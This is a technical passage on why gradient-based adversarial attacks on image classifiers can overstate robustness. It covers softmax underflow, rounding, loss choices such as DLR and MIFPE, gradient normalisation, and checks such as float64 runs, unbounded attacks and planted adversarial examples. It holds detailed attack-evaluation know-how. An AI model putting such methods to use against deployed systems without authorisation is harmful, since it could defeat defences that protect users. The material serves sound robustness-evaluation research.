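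The division also changes the direction of the attack. If $a$ is the true logit minus the runner-up and $b$ is the true logit minus the third, the derivatives of the loss for a correctly classified image are $1/b$ for the runner-up, $-a/b^2$ for the third class and $-(b-a)/b^2$ for the true class. With logits of 10, 0 and −0.1, these are 0.0990, −0.0980 and −0.0010. The attack therefore mostly pushes the two wrong logits apart and hardly lowers the true one. Croce and Hein chose the denominator to favour points where the runner-up is close to the true class and the third class is well behind, which helps near the boundary but can misdirect the attack far from it.

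Another failure occurs when the denominator of the DLR loss is tiny. Deep Neural Rejection is a defence that adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. When Pintor and colleagues attacked it on 100 images, APGD left 20% robust accuracy with the DLR loss but 2% with cross-entropy. They inspected the outputs by hand and found that the scores tended to be equal, because the last part of the model gives low scores to any input unlike its training examples. They say this makes the denominator extremely small and the loss saturate.

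They don't spell out the arithmetic, but the formula suggests rounding as the mechanism. If three scores lie within 10⁻⁸ of −1, float32 stores them all as −1, and when they are slightly further apart, their differences are mostly rounding error. The ratio of two such differences determines how much weight each of the three logits gets, and APGD also uses this ratio to judge its progress. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, since nearly equal logits give nearly equal probabilities. A run in double precision would test this explanation.

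Cross-entropy is therefore not always the loss that needs replacing. On this defence it worked better than DLR and about as well as Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack, which left 3%. That attack ran for more steps and avoided getting stuck in the rejection class.

### A scale for every image

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits at every step. Write Δ for the gap between the two largest logits. Their loss, MIFPE, is

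$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = \text{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta_{\text{detached}}},\, y\right), \qquad T = 1.$$

"Detached" means that backpropagation treats Δ as a constant. A two-class model has a rescaled margin of exactly 1 on every image it classifies correctly, so if Δ were not detached, the loss would be constant and its gradient zero. With Δ detached, the two-class loss has a usable gradient. It also cannot underflow, because the true class has a probability of 0.73 until the attack succeeds, however large the original margin was.

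The formula can fail at the decision boundary, where Δ approaches zero. If the top two logits are stored as equal, it divides by zero, and multiplying the logits by the resulting infinity leads to NaN in the softmax. Such ties are rare in float32 but more likely in float16, where neighbouring values near 3.8 are about 0.002 apart. The formula has no guard against this, so an implementation should set a minimum for Δ.

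Yu and colleagues replace the fixed $T = 1$ with a value calculated at each step. With the scale written as $c = t/\Delta$, their bound on the relative rounding error, given earlier for unscaled logits, becomes

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{c\,(1-p_y)\,\lVert\nabla_x(z_{(2)} - z_{(1)})\rVert},$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is a fixed rounding error, 2⁻²³ in float32, and $p_y$ is the true class's probability after rescaling. The bound is smallest where $c(1-p_y)$ is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

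$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\,B(B-1)}{-S}, \quad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}, \quad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{(1)})\,e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}.$$

$B$ and $S$ depend on $t$, so the code has to solve the equation numerically. The solution is always about 1.28 for two classes, and about 2.1 for ten classes when all nine wrong ones are tied. These values are close enough to 1 that the new loss, T-MIFPE, should behave much like MIFPE. After the attack succeeds, a different rule sets the scale, but by then the image already counts as broken.

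Yu and colleagues illustrate the theory with ten logits: 3.8, 3.6, 2.5, 1.7, 0.8, 0.4, −0.9, −1.3, −1.5 and −2.1. The true class has the largest logit, so Δ is 0.2, and MIFPE multiplies the logits by 5. The table shows the calculation. The error bounds assume that the gradients of the top two logits differ by a vector of length 1.

| | Cross-entropy | MIFPE | T-MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits multiplied by | 1 | 5 | 6.36 |
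| Total probability of the wrong classes | 0.569 | 0.270 | 0.219 |
| That probability times the multiplier | 0.569 | 1.349 | 1.393 |
| Bound on the relative error, float32 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Runner-up's share of the wrong classes' weight | 62% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Third class's share | 21% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

MIFPE more than halves the error bound, but the bound was already about two parts in ten million, so this has almost no practical effect. The last two rows change far more. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the runner-up at a rate of 0.1 and lowers the third class at a rate of 0.5, both relative to the true class. Ignoring the other classes, cross-entropy gives 0.62 × 0.1 − 0.21 × 0.5, or about −0.04, so the attack darkens the pixel. MIFPE gives about +0.1, so the attack brightens it, and rounding doesn't cause this reversal.

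### What the repaired attacks found

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss, using momentum and a shrinking step size. They took the AutoAttack figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, where the attacks use at least 4,900 steps. Neural Level Sets is the model by Atzmon and colleagues whose logits Croce and Hein rescaled. The large model comes from Gowal and colleagues, and the other three rows are named after the methods that produced the models.

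| Model | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Level Sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Large model | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

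Changing the loss lowers the apparent robustness of Neural Level Sets by 39 points, and the plain logit loss does this as well as T-MIFPE. Switching to a newer attack may not be enough by itself. GAMA-PGD beat cross-entropy on most of the CIFAR-10 models at this budget, but it left Neural Level Sets with 79.69% apparent robustness.

On the other fourteen CIFAR-10 models tested with an ℓ∞ budget, switching from cross-entropy to T-MIFPE lowered measured robustness by 0.64 to 3.19 points. A drop of that size can change a model's place on a leaderboard but wouldn't show that a seemingly robust model is fragile. On YOPO and MMA, the logit and DLR losses produced weaker attacks than cross-entropy, so switching to them would have made these models look slightly more robust.

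T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points on any model tested, and it did slightly worse on two ImageNet models. Yu and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so differences of a few hundredths of a point, or a few images in 10,000, may be due to chance. Both losses are useful mainly because they are fast. On many models, 100 steps with them come within a few tenths of a point of a far longer attack.

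MMA is an exception, as its robust accuracy is still more than seven points higher under T-MIFPE than under AutoAttack. In Croce and Hein's tests of an MMA-trained model, robust accuracy was 50.26% under the untargeted DLR loss but 41.74% when the attack targeted nine wrong classes in turn. This suggests that the attack needed to try other classes, and making a single gradient more accurate would not make it do so.

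Yu and Xu also put their MIFPE loss into existing attacks. On one model, accuracy fell from 79.83% to 49.76% under FGSM, from 79.79% to 40.06% under PGD, from 45.90% to 40.49% under APGD (which had used the DLR loss), and from 40.22% to 39.89% under the full AutoAttack. The caption names the model as TRADES, but the figures match Neural Level Sets, and the captions of two tables appear to have been swapped. The drop is largest for PGD and very small for AutoAttack, which already contains attacks that don't rely on cross-entropy.

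### Does rounding explain the gains?

Yu and Xu describe floating-point error as a fundamental reason gradient attacks fail. They distinguish underflow, which makes the gradient zero, from rounding, which makes it inaccurate. The evidence for underflow is strong, because most gaps between the top two logits on Neural Level Sets are in the thousands, far above the margin of about 103 at which they calculate that single precision underflows. Even float64 would return zero at such gaps.

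The ballot classifiers give even cleaner evidence because they have only one wrong class, so the two losses cannot differ in how they weight the wrong classes. In a two-class model, cross-entropy always rises with the logit difference, so the gradients of both losses point in the same direction. In exact arithmetic, APGD with a sign step would therefore behave identically under either loss. But at 8/255, the ResNet-20 trained on the larger ballot dataset kept .304 accuracy under cross-entropy and 0 under the logit difference. Apart from any effect of different random starts, this gap must come from numerical error.

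Rounding is a much less convincing explanation for the gains of two or three points on ordinary robust models. The theory treats the rounding error as a fixed absolute amount, which suits the subtraction $1 - p_y$ when $p_y$ is close to 1. Float32 values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so storing $p_y$ can introduce an error of 3 × 10⁻⁸. That error matters a lot if the true difference is 10⁻⁷ and very little if it is 0.5.

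The spacing between floating-point numbers shrinks along with the numbers, so a product of 10⁻⁵ usually has about the same relative error as a product of 10. Multiplying a gradient by a larger $c$ therefore doesn't make it more accurate, unless the smaller version would have underflowed. The theory predicts an improvement because it assumes that the absolute error stays the same while the gradient grows.

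For the TRADES model, the gaps in Yu and Xu's histogram are all below about 10. At a gap of 10, float32 rounding changes the true class's derivative by roughly 0.1%, and the error shrinks as the attack narrows the gap. An error of that size would flip the sign of a pixel's gradient only where large contributions nearly cancel.

Yu and Xu attacked this model in float16, float32 and float64, which can separate the two explanations. Moving from float32 to float64 makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so if rounding had been protecting some of the images, the float64 attack should have broken them. Robust accuracy under ordinary PGD stayed nearly the same. When they fixed $T$ at different values, the attack's strength also varied in a similar way in all three formats, except that underflow stopped the attack at a different $T$ in each. Yu and Xu conclude that extra precision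 can't solve the problem, but a simpler reading is that rounding was not the problem on this model.

The run covers only the TRADES model, and Yu and colleagues' later paper includes float64 only as a calculated curve, not as an attack. But another model in the 2023 study, trained with hypersphere embedding, supports the same conclusion. Its gaps are all below 1, so the wrong classes have a total probability of at least 0.27, and $1 - p_y$ is never small enough for rounding to matter. Even so, MIFPE cut its robust accuracy from 61.43% to 53.85%, the largest drop for any CIFAR-10 model apart from Neural Level Sets. MIFPE enlarges the logits when gaps are below 1, so its effect is to shift weight towards the runner-up.

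The same shift can explain a pattern that Yu and Xu attribute to rounding. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, they found that the margin under cross-entropy fell quickly towards zero in the first few steps and then stayed positive. They suggest that the relative error grows near the boundary. In float32, the relative error in $1 - p_y$ should shrink there, because $p_y$ is about one half or less and the subtraction is accurate. More likely, the attack stalls because cross-entropy still gives considerable weight to the third and fourth classes, as in the worked example, when a small further gain for the runner-up would be enough.

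MIFPE concentrates on fewer wrong classes as the attack proceeds. If the true logit in the worked example were 8.6, Δ would be 5 and the multiplier 0.2. The third class would have 80% as much weight as the runner-up, compared with 0.4% when Δ is 0.2. This may be why MIFPE also beats the logit loss, which uses only one wrong class at a time and has no exponentials that rounding could corrupt. Yu and Xu list control over the number of logits involved among the advantages of their loss.

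They have some direct evidence for rounding in float16. When they varied $T$ on the TRADES model, the share of zero entries in the perturbation rose and fell along with robust accuracy. But $T$ also sets the weights of the wrong classes, so this experiment changes both the rounding and the weights. Rounding is also a more plausible cause for models whose margins lie between about 17 and 87, where float32 loses the true-class term without the gradient becoming zero.

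### Normalising the gradient

When a gradient is too short for the attack's step but still points in a useful direction, dividing it by its norm repairs the attack without changing the loss. For example, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" combines several detectors of adversarial examples, and Pintor and colleagues tested one of these detectors on 100 images. The first attack ran for 50 steps without normalisation. The loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps for 74% of the images, and even with no limit on the size of the change, the attack failed on eight images out of ten. When they normalised the gradient and doubled the number of steps, robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1%.

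Pintor and colleagues don't separate the effect of normalising from the effect of the extra steps. The loss was still falling at the end of the first attack, so extra steps alone might have broken some images. But doubling the number of tiny steps would move an image only about twice as far if the gradient stayed the same size, so normalisation probably caused most of the drop in robustness. A run with 50 normalised steps would settle this.

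Normalisation alone does not repair an attack if the loss steers it in the wrong direction. On the same defence, APGD left 3% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. Pintor and colleagues explain that the DLR attack could not evade the detector.

Normalising the step gives a wrong gradient the same length as a correct one. If the softmax has lost the true-class term, dividing by the norm doesn't restore it, and a gradient made of rounding error now moves the image by a full step. The code must also compute a separate norm for each image. If it divides a whole batch by one norm, an image with a gradient of length 10⁻¹² barely moves when the other gradients are of ordinary size, and the attack still fails on it.

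## How do the checks tell a robust model from a numerical artefact?

If a repaired attack fools the model on many more images, the original robustness score was too high. A model is harder to judge if it still looks robust after the repair, or if its gradients are small but not zero. Both numerical errors and real robustness produce small gradients.

### Small gradients in robust models

For a small ℓ∞ budget ε, a straight-line estimate of the highest loss that an attack can reach is

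$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert_1,$$

where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute slopes. If the loss barely rises anywhere within the budget, the slopes must be small. Gomes's measurements fit this. The sixteen defended models without signs of masking had smaller gradients than the three undefended ones.

Input-gradient regularisation adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss, to train the network to have small gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried it in 2017 and found that their networks resisted adversarial examples generated against other networks. Those examples don't depend on the defended network's own gradients, so gradient masking can't easily explain the result.

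However, a network can also lower this penalty by becoming overconfident. Doubling large logits on a correctly classified image shrinks the cross-entropy gradient without moving the decision boundary.

The gradient of the logit margin is better at distinguishing a robust model from a numerical artefact. Dividing the margin by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's components gives a linear estimate of the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this estimate. The table compares two invented two-class models.

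| | Robust model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 120 |
| Sum of the margin's absolute slopes | 20 | 12,000 |
| Sum of the loss's absolute slopes, in float32 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Estimated distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The second model's boundary is ten times closer, well inside a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), even though its loss gradient makes it look safer.

This estimate can be badly wrong too. CLEVER, a robustness score published in 2018, uses a similar ratio, but replaces the slope at the image with an estimate of the steepest slope nearby, based on gradients at randomly sampled points. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, a note from the same year, Ian Goodfellow objected that masking makes the sampled slopes too small. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels, every sampled slope is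 zero and the ratio is infinite, although a small change that pushes pixels across a rounding threshold might still alter the label. CLEVER's designers later proposed combining it with BPDA to deal with masking, but a score computed from gradients still can't show whether those gradients are reliable.

### Changing the attack and leaving the model alone

A better approach is to change the arithmetic or the search and see whether the score changes. These changes don't affect the model's decisions, apart from rare near-ties, so its true robust accuracy at a given budget stays the same. The table lists the expected result under each hypothesis.

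| Change to the attack | If the model is robust | If the arithmetic hid adversarial examples | What can confuse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it in float64 | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls | Very large margins give a zero gradient in float64 too |
| Divide the logits by a constant | Accuracy changes little, or rises if the constant is a bad choice | Accuracy falls | The constant also changes the weights of the wrong classes |
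| Use the logit or DLR loss | Accuracy changes by a few points | Accuracy falls a lot | These losses have failures of their own |
| Raise the budget in stages | Accuracy falls steadily to zero | Accuracy levels off, or even rises | A larger budget may let the attack escape from a flat region |
| Remove the limit | Every image breaks | Some images survive | The search can get lost far from the image |
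| Use a gradient-free attack | It breaks fewer images than the gradient attack | It breaks more | It needs many queries, and randomness in the model can defeat it |
| Replace the gradient with random noise | Noise raises the loss much less | Noise does about as well | Accuracy is the same if neither breaks anything |

At a fixed budget, any fall in accuracy proves that the first score was too high, but arithmetic may not be the reason. A jagged loss or a poor choice of target class can produce most of the same results. The float64 run is the only check that changes nothing but the arithmetic. A claim of numerical failure is strongest when the attack's log also contains zero gradients or NaN for the images that the new run breaks.

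An unchanged score is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the test. On Atzmon's model, for example, an unchanged score in float64 would be uninformative, because the margins are too large for that format as well. These tests need only cover the surviving images, which also reduces the time the slow ones take.

### Random noise in place of the gradient

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied several of these tests to defences that compress and decompress an image before it is classified. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet behind each defence. Hyperprior is a learned compression model built to keep the output close to the original. CRDR is another, but its "realism" setting lets it invent plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves. The rows below come from PGD attacks on 5,000 images.

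| Defence | Direction followed | Steps | No attack | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | gradient | 400 | 79.20% | 78.92% | 77.84% |
| Hyperprior | random noise | 400 | 79.20% | 79.22% | 76.58% |
| JPEG | gradient | 400 | 71.02% | 0.26% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, high realism | gradient | 10 | 62.02% | 36.10% | 13.86% |
| CRDR, high realism | gradient | 400 | 62.02% | 19.22% | 1.30% |

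On Hyperprior, the gradient did no better than noise, and at 16/255 it did slightly worse. Räber and colleagues conclude that Hyperprior's apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. Their strongest evidence is a BPDA attack that reduced accuracy to 0.98% at 4/255, using a small network trained to imitate the compressor in the backward pass.

They don't report why Hyperprior's gradient was useless. Learned compressors usually round their internal code to whole numbers, which could make the gradient zero. But a nonzero gradient pointing in a poor direction would give similar accuracy. Recording whether the attack changed the image would distinguish these explanations.

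The noise test is weak when it measures only accuracy, because if a model has no adversarial examples within the budget, neither the gradient step nor the noise will lower accuracy. The rise in the loss is more informative. Under a linear approximation, a sign step along the gradient raises the loss by ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, while a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically changes it by only ε times the ℓ2 norm. If all the gradient's entries have about the same size, the gradient step's effect is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of pixel values, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Even on a robust model, the gradient step should therefore raise the loss much more than noise does.

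Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR's robustness is mostly genuine, partly because the attack nearly always succeeds at large budgets. Success at 16/255 shows that the gradient is useful somewhere, but it doesn't show that the result at 4/255 is reliable, since an image may sit in a flat region that the attack can leave only with the larger budget. Going from 10 to 400 steps nearly halved the accuracy at 4/255, but most of the drop had occurred by 200 steps, when accuracy was 19.94%, so the attack was close to its limit. Their plots of the loss around an image also showed some masking for CRDR, at about the same level for high and low realism.

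### Four indicators for the search

The two early indicators of Pintor and colleagues look for missing gradients and unstable predictions. The other four examine what the attack did:

- Silent success is positive when the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a final point that isn't one. The remedy is to keep the best point.
- Incomplete optimisation is positive when the loss was still improving noticeably at the end. The remedy is more steps or a larger step size.
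- Transfer failure applies when the attack targets a substitute for the real model. It is positive when the result fools the substitute but not the real model.
- Unconstrained attack failure is positive when the attack fails with no limit on the size of the change. Someone then has to design a better loss by hand.

For incomplete optimisation, write $B_t$ for the best loss found up to step $t$ of $n$. The indicator computes

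$$D = \frac{|B_n - B_{n-k}|}{\max_t B_t - \min_t B_t}$$

with $k = 10$ and is positive if $D$ is at least 1%. One of the re-examined defences, an ensemble of diverse networks, had originally faced only ten steps of PGD. The last ten steps were then the whole attack, so $D$ was 1 for every image on which the loss improved at all. The warning was still correct, since 100 steps cut robust accuracy from 48% to 0%.

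This indicator can't detect an attack that never started. If the loss is stored as 0 at every step, $D$ is 0/0. Pintor and colleagues report a mean of 0.00000 for the distilled network, where the search made no progress, so their code evidently returns zero in that case. They report the same value for an adversarially trained network, where the attack was run properly and the search converged.

A robustness score can also be falsely high because the attack fails to transfer from a substitute network to the defended model. An attack made on a substitute without the JPEG compression step left the defended model with 74% accuracy, and 78% of the images fooled the substitute but not the defended model. Using PGD and approximating the compression with BPDA brought accuracy down to 1%.

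### k-Winners-Take-All

The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows that a model can appear much more robust than it is without any numerical fault. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly and its gradient at any one point is a poor guide to how it changes nearby.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluation, 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and got 67% robust accuracy. The gradient was available, but predictions were unstable on all ten images checked. Silent successes, where the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that failed, occurred on 23% of images. If that means 23% of all 100 images, keeping the best point alone would have lowered robust accuracy to about 44%.

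The repaired attack kept the best point it found, ran for longer and averaged the loss over 2,000 random neighbours of the image to smooth out the jumps. It reduced robust accuracy to 9%. APGD, which did not use this averaging, reduced it only to 35% with cross-entropy loss and 28% with DLR loss. The repaired attack still had incomplete optimisation on 6% of images and failed on two images out of ten even with no limit on the perturbation size, so 9% may also overstate the model's robustness.

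Switching to float64 would probably not have revealed this fault, because the jumps are part of the function the model computes and higher precision doesn't remove them.

### Six published models and the unbounded attack

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six published robust models. They used 100 images for robust accuracy at 8/255 and ten for the unbounded test. In each cell, the first figure is for cross-entropy and the second for DLR.

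| Model | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Failures without a limit, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 90% / 90% | 10 / 10 |
| Carmon | 59% / 55% | 4 / 3 |
| Sehwag | 62% / 57% | 4 / 4 |
| Wu | 62% / 59% | 4 / 3 |
| Ding | 47% / 49% | 2 / 2 |
| Rebuffi | 64% / 65% | 4 / 5 |

All six evaluations were judged unreliable. The logic is sound up to a point. Adversarial examples exist when perturbation size is unlimited, so every failure means the search missed one. A robust model can also pass the test. The control, an adversarially trained network with 48% robust accuracy, produced no failures.

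But an attack's failure far from the image is weak evidence about how well it searches close to the image. APGD normally starts with a step of twice the budget. If the unbounded runs kept that rule with a budget of 1, the first step would have pushed every pixel with a nonzero gradient to 0 or 1, producing an image unlike anything in the training data. The control doesn't rule this out because it used plain PGD with a fixed step of 0.03.

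The number of failures doesn't track the size of the error either. Ding's MMA-trained model had the fewest failures, yet in the loss comparisons above, MMA-trained models were the ones that lost seven points or more when attacks targeted particular classes or AutoAttack was used. With ten images, the counts are also very imprecise. Four failures out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

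So the test seems too sensitive to justify rejecting an evaluation by itself, at least when one failure in ten is enough to fail. Stutz's model is an exception, because its 90% score and ten failures out of ten look like the distilled network's result. That score needs to be checked with another attack before it is accepted. For the other five models, raising the budget in stages would be more informative, since it shows where the search begins to fail.

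### When a gradient-free attack does better

An attack with access to the gradient has more information than one that sees only the model's outputs, so it should break more images. The public leaderboard RobustBench treats the opposite result as a warning sign. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues write in *RobustBench* that they flag evaluations that may be unreliable, then run further attacks designed for the model. According to Pintor and colleagues, the flag uses the same comparison with Square Attack, which sees only outputs, as AutoAttack's own warning.

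After the gradient attacks had finished on k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten further points, to 18.50%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.40%. That is close to the 9% from the repaired gradient attack, although the two evaluations used different test samples.

RobustBench also excludes models that have zero gradients in general, use randomness or run an optimisation at test time. Croce and colleagues say they know of no defence based solely on zero gradients that achieves competitive robustness, which is a useful starting assumption for an evaluator who finds zeros. However, the rule is about models that quantise their inputs, and a zero caused by softmax underflow disappears when the loss changes. Atzmon's model has almost all-zero gradients under cross-entropy and still has an AutoAttack score on the leaderboard.

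An attack called "gradient-free" may still need slopes from the model. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, attacked ReLU networks, which are linear within each of a huge number of small regions. Their attack picks a region, solves for the nearest point in it where the label changes, then samples a new region near the best point so far. It takes no gradient steps on a loss, but it needs the slopes of the logits in each region, so, like a gradient-based attack, it would fail on a model whose logits had zero slope.

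One test used 500 MNIST digits and a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, but attacked it with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. PGD from one start left 81.2% accuracy, PGD from 10,000 starts left 53.6%, and the new attack left 3.2%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which avoids the softmax, still left 64.4% after 100,000 iterations, so softmax underflow can't be the main reason accuracy stayed high under PGD. On two large CIFAR-10 networks, the accuracies left by PGD with 1,000 restarts and by the new attack never differed by more than three points, which suggests that the gradient search was working there. The drawback is time, since 500 images on another CIFAR-10 network took about 150 hours on one graphics card.

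### Planting an adversarial example

All these tests share a difficulty, which is that nobody knows whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around it by putting one there. For each test image, they do the following:

1. Keep every layer of the model except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly on its edge.
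3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inside" and "edge", until it separates the two sets perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

The unaltered image counts as "inside", so every edge point is a known adversarial example. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. A random search with about as many tries as the attack shows how hard the test is. If random search does nearly as well, passing is only weak evidence that the attack works.

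The original evaluations of thirteen published defences were all too weak, and eleven of them failed the test. In one case, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. The code had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the attack from 20 steps to 75 gave it a perfect score on the test and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

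The test missed problems in the two weak evaluations that passed it. In one, the attack worked but aimed away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test didn't detect this error because the new classifier gets every unaltered image right, so the predicted and true labels are the same. In the other, random search already succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy.

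Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the newly trained last layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones. This is essential for detecting numerical faults, because if the new layer produced small logits, the attack could pass the test even if the original model's logits saturate the softmax. An evaluator who suspects underflow should compare the margins too. The usual DLR loss needs a third logit, so it can't be tested unchanged in this two-class set-up.

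An attack must pass the test before its result can be trusted, but passing doesn't prove that the defence is robust. If an attack fails the test, it can't reliably show whether the defence is robust or weak. In four of the thirteen cases, even the improved attacks that broke the defence failed the test, so stronger attacks may exist.

### Clean readings on a model that isn't robust

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* gives the clearest warning against trusting gradients just because they pass the checks. Its models have a small denoising network in front of an image classifier. Only this front end is trained, for at most one epoch with a very low learning rate. It is differentiable and has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow.

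The ResNet-152 version had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD but 0% under BPDA, even though its gradients contained no NaN or infinite values. An evaluator who checked only for those values would have passed a model with no robustness.

Gradient-free attacks showed that the single models were much less robust than they appeared under PGD. A smaller ResNet-18 with a front end kept 88% accuracy under PGD, but only 5% under a version that estimated slopes by finite differences. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 42% accuracy compared with 53% for finite differences. With the front end, the loss was probably too jagged for the slope at a single point to be useful. A finite-difference check with several step sizes might catch this.

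Randomness then made the gradient-free attacks fail too. The next table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images, under perturbations of up to 8/255, for adversarially trained classifiers with front ends. The ensemble has three such models and picks one at random for each query.

| Attack | Single model | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
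| The same, followed by Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial examples made without the front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Square Attack removes 51 points from the single model's accuracy after the gradient attacks have failed, which is a clear warning, but it removes only 1.6 points from the ensemble's. The ensemble's 90.8% accuracy would be outstanding if it were true, but the last attack, which exploits the fact that the front end barely changes the image, left only 18.2%. RobustBench would have rejected the ensemble for its randomness. The paper traced gradients only on single models with front ends, so it doesn't show that this ensemble's gradients were free of numerical faults.

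Larger attack budgets would have helped here. In the paper's plots for CIFAR-10, the accuracy of models with front ends declined slowly and did not reach zero even when the attack could change every pixel completely.

### Reporting the survivors that nobody tested

Suppose an evaluator attacks a classifier on 1,000 images and logs the gradients. The results are invented, but their proportions are no more unusual than those of the ballot classifiers.

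| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before the attack | 60 |
| Broken by the attack | 320 |
| Survived, with a zero gradient at every step | 410 |
| Survived, with a nonzero gradient at some step | 210 |

The robust accuracy would usually be reported as 62%, which is a correct upper bound, but the gradient search never tested 410 of the 620 inputs that survived the attack. If an attack with a working gradient broke all 410 and nothing else, robust accuracy would fall to 21%, whereas it would stay at 62% if the attack broke no more inputs. A stronger attack might also break some of the other 210, so 21% is not a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

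The 410 untested images may not behave like the rest, because images with zero gradients have the largest margins and so are not a random sample. The attack broke 320 of the 530 correctly classified images that it could work on, or 60%. Applying that rate to the 410 would give an estimated robust accuracy of about 37%. On the ballots, however, the images with zero gradients all survived a proper attack at 8/255 on one ResNet-20 and all broke on another.

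The evaluator should attack the 410 images again with a loss that doesn't underflow. If that takes too long, a random sample of them is enough for an estimate. If the evaluator picks 100 and the new attack breaks 85, then probably between 9% and 23% of the 410 would survive, or roughly 38 to 96 images. Adding the 210 gives a robust accuracy under the combined attacks of about 25% to 31%.

If no second attack was run, the report should give the two groups of survivors separately: "Robust accuracy is at most 62.0%. This includes the 41.0% of images on which the attack had a zero gradient at every step."
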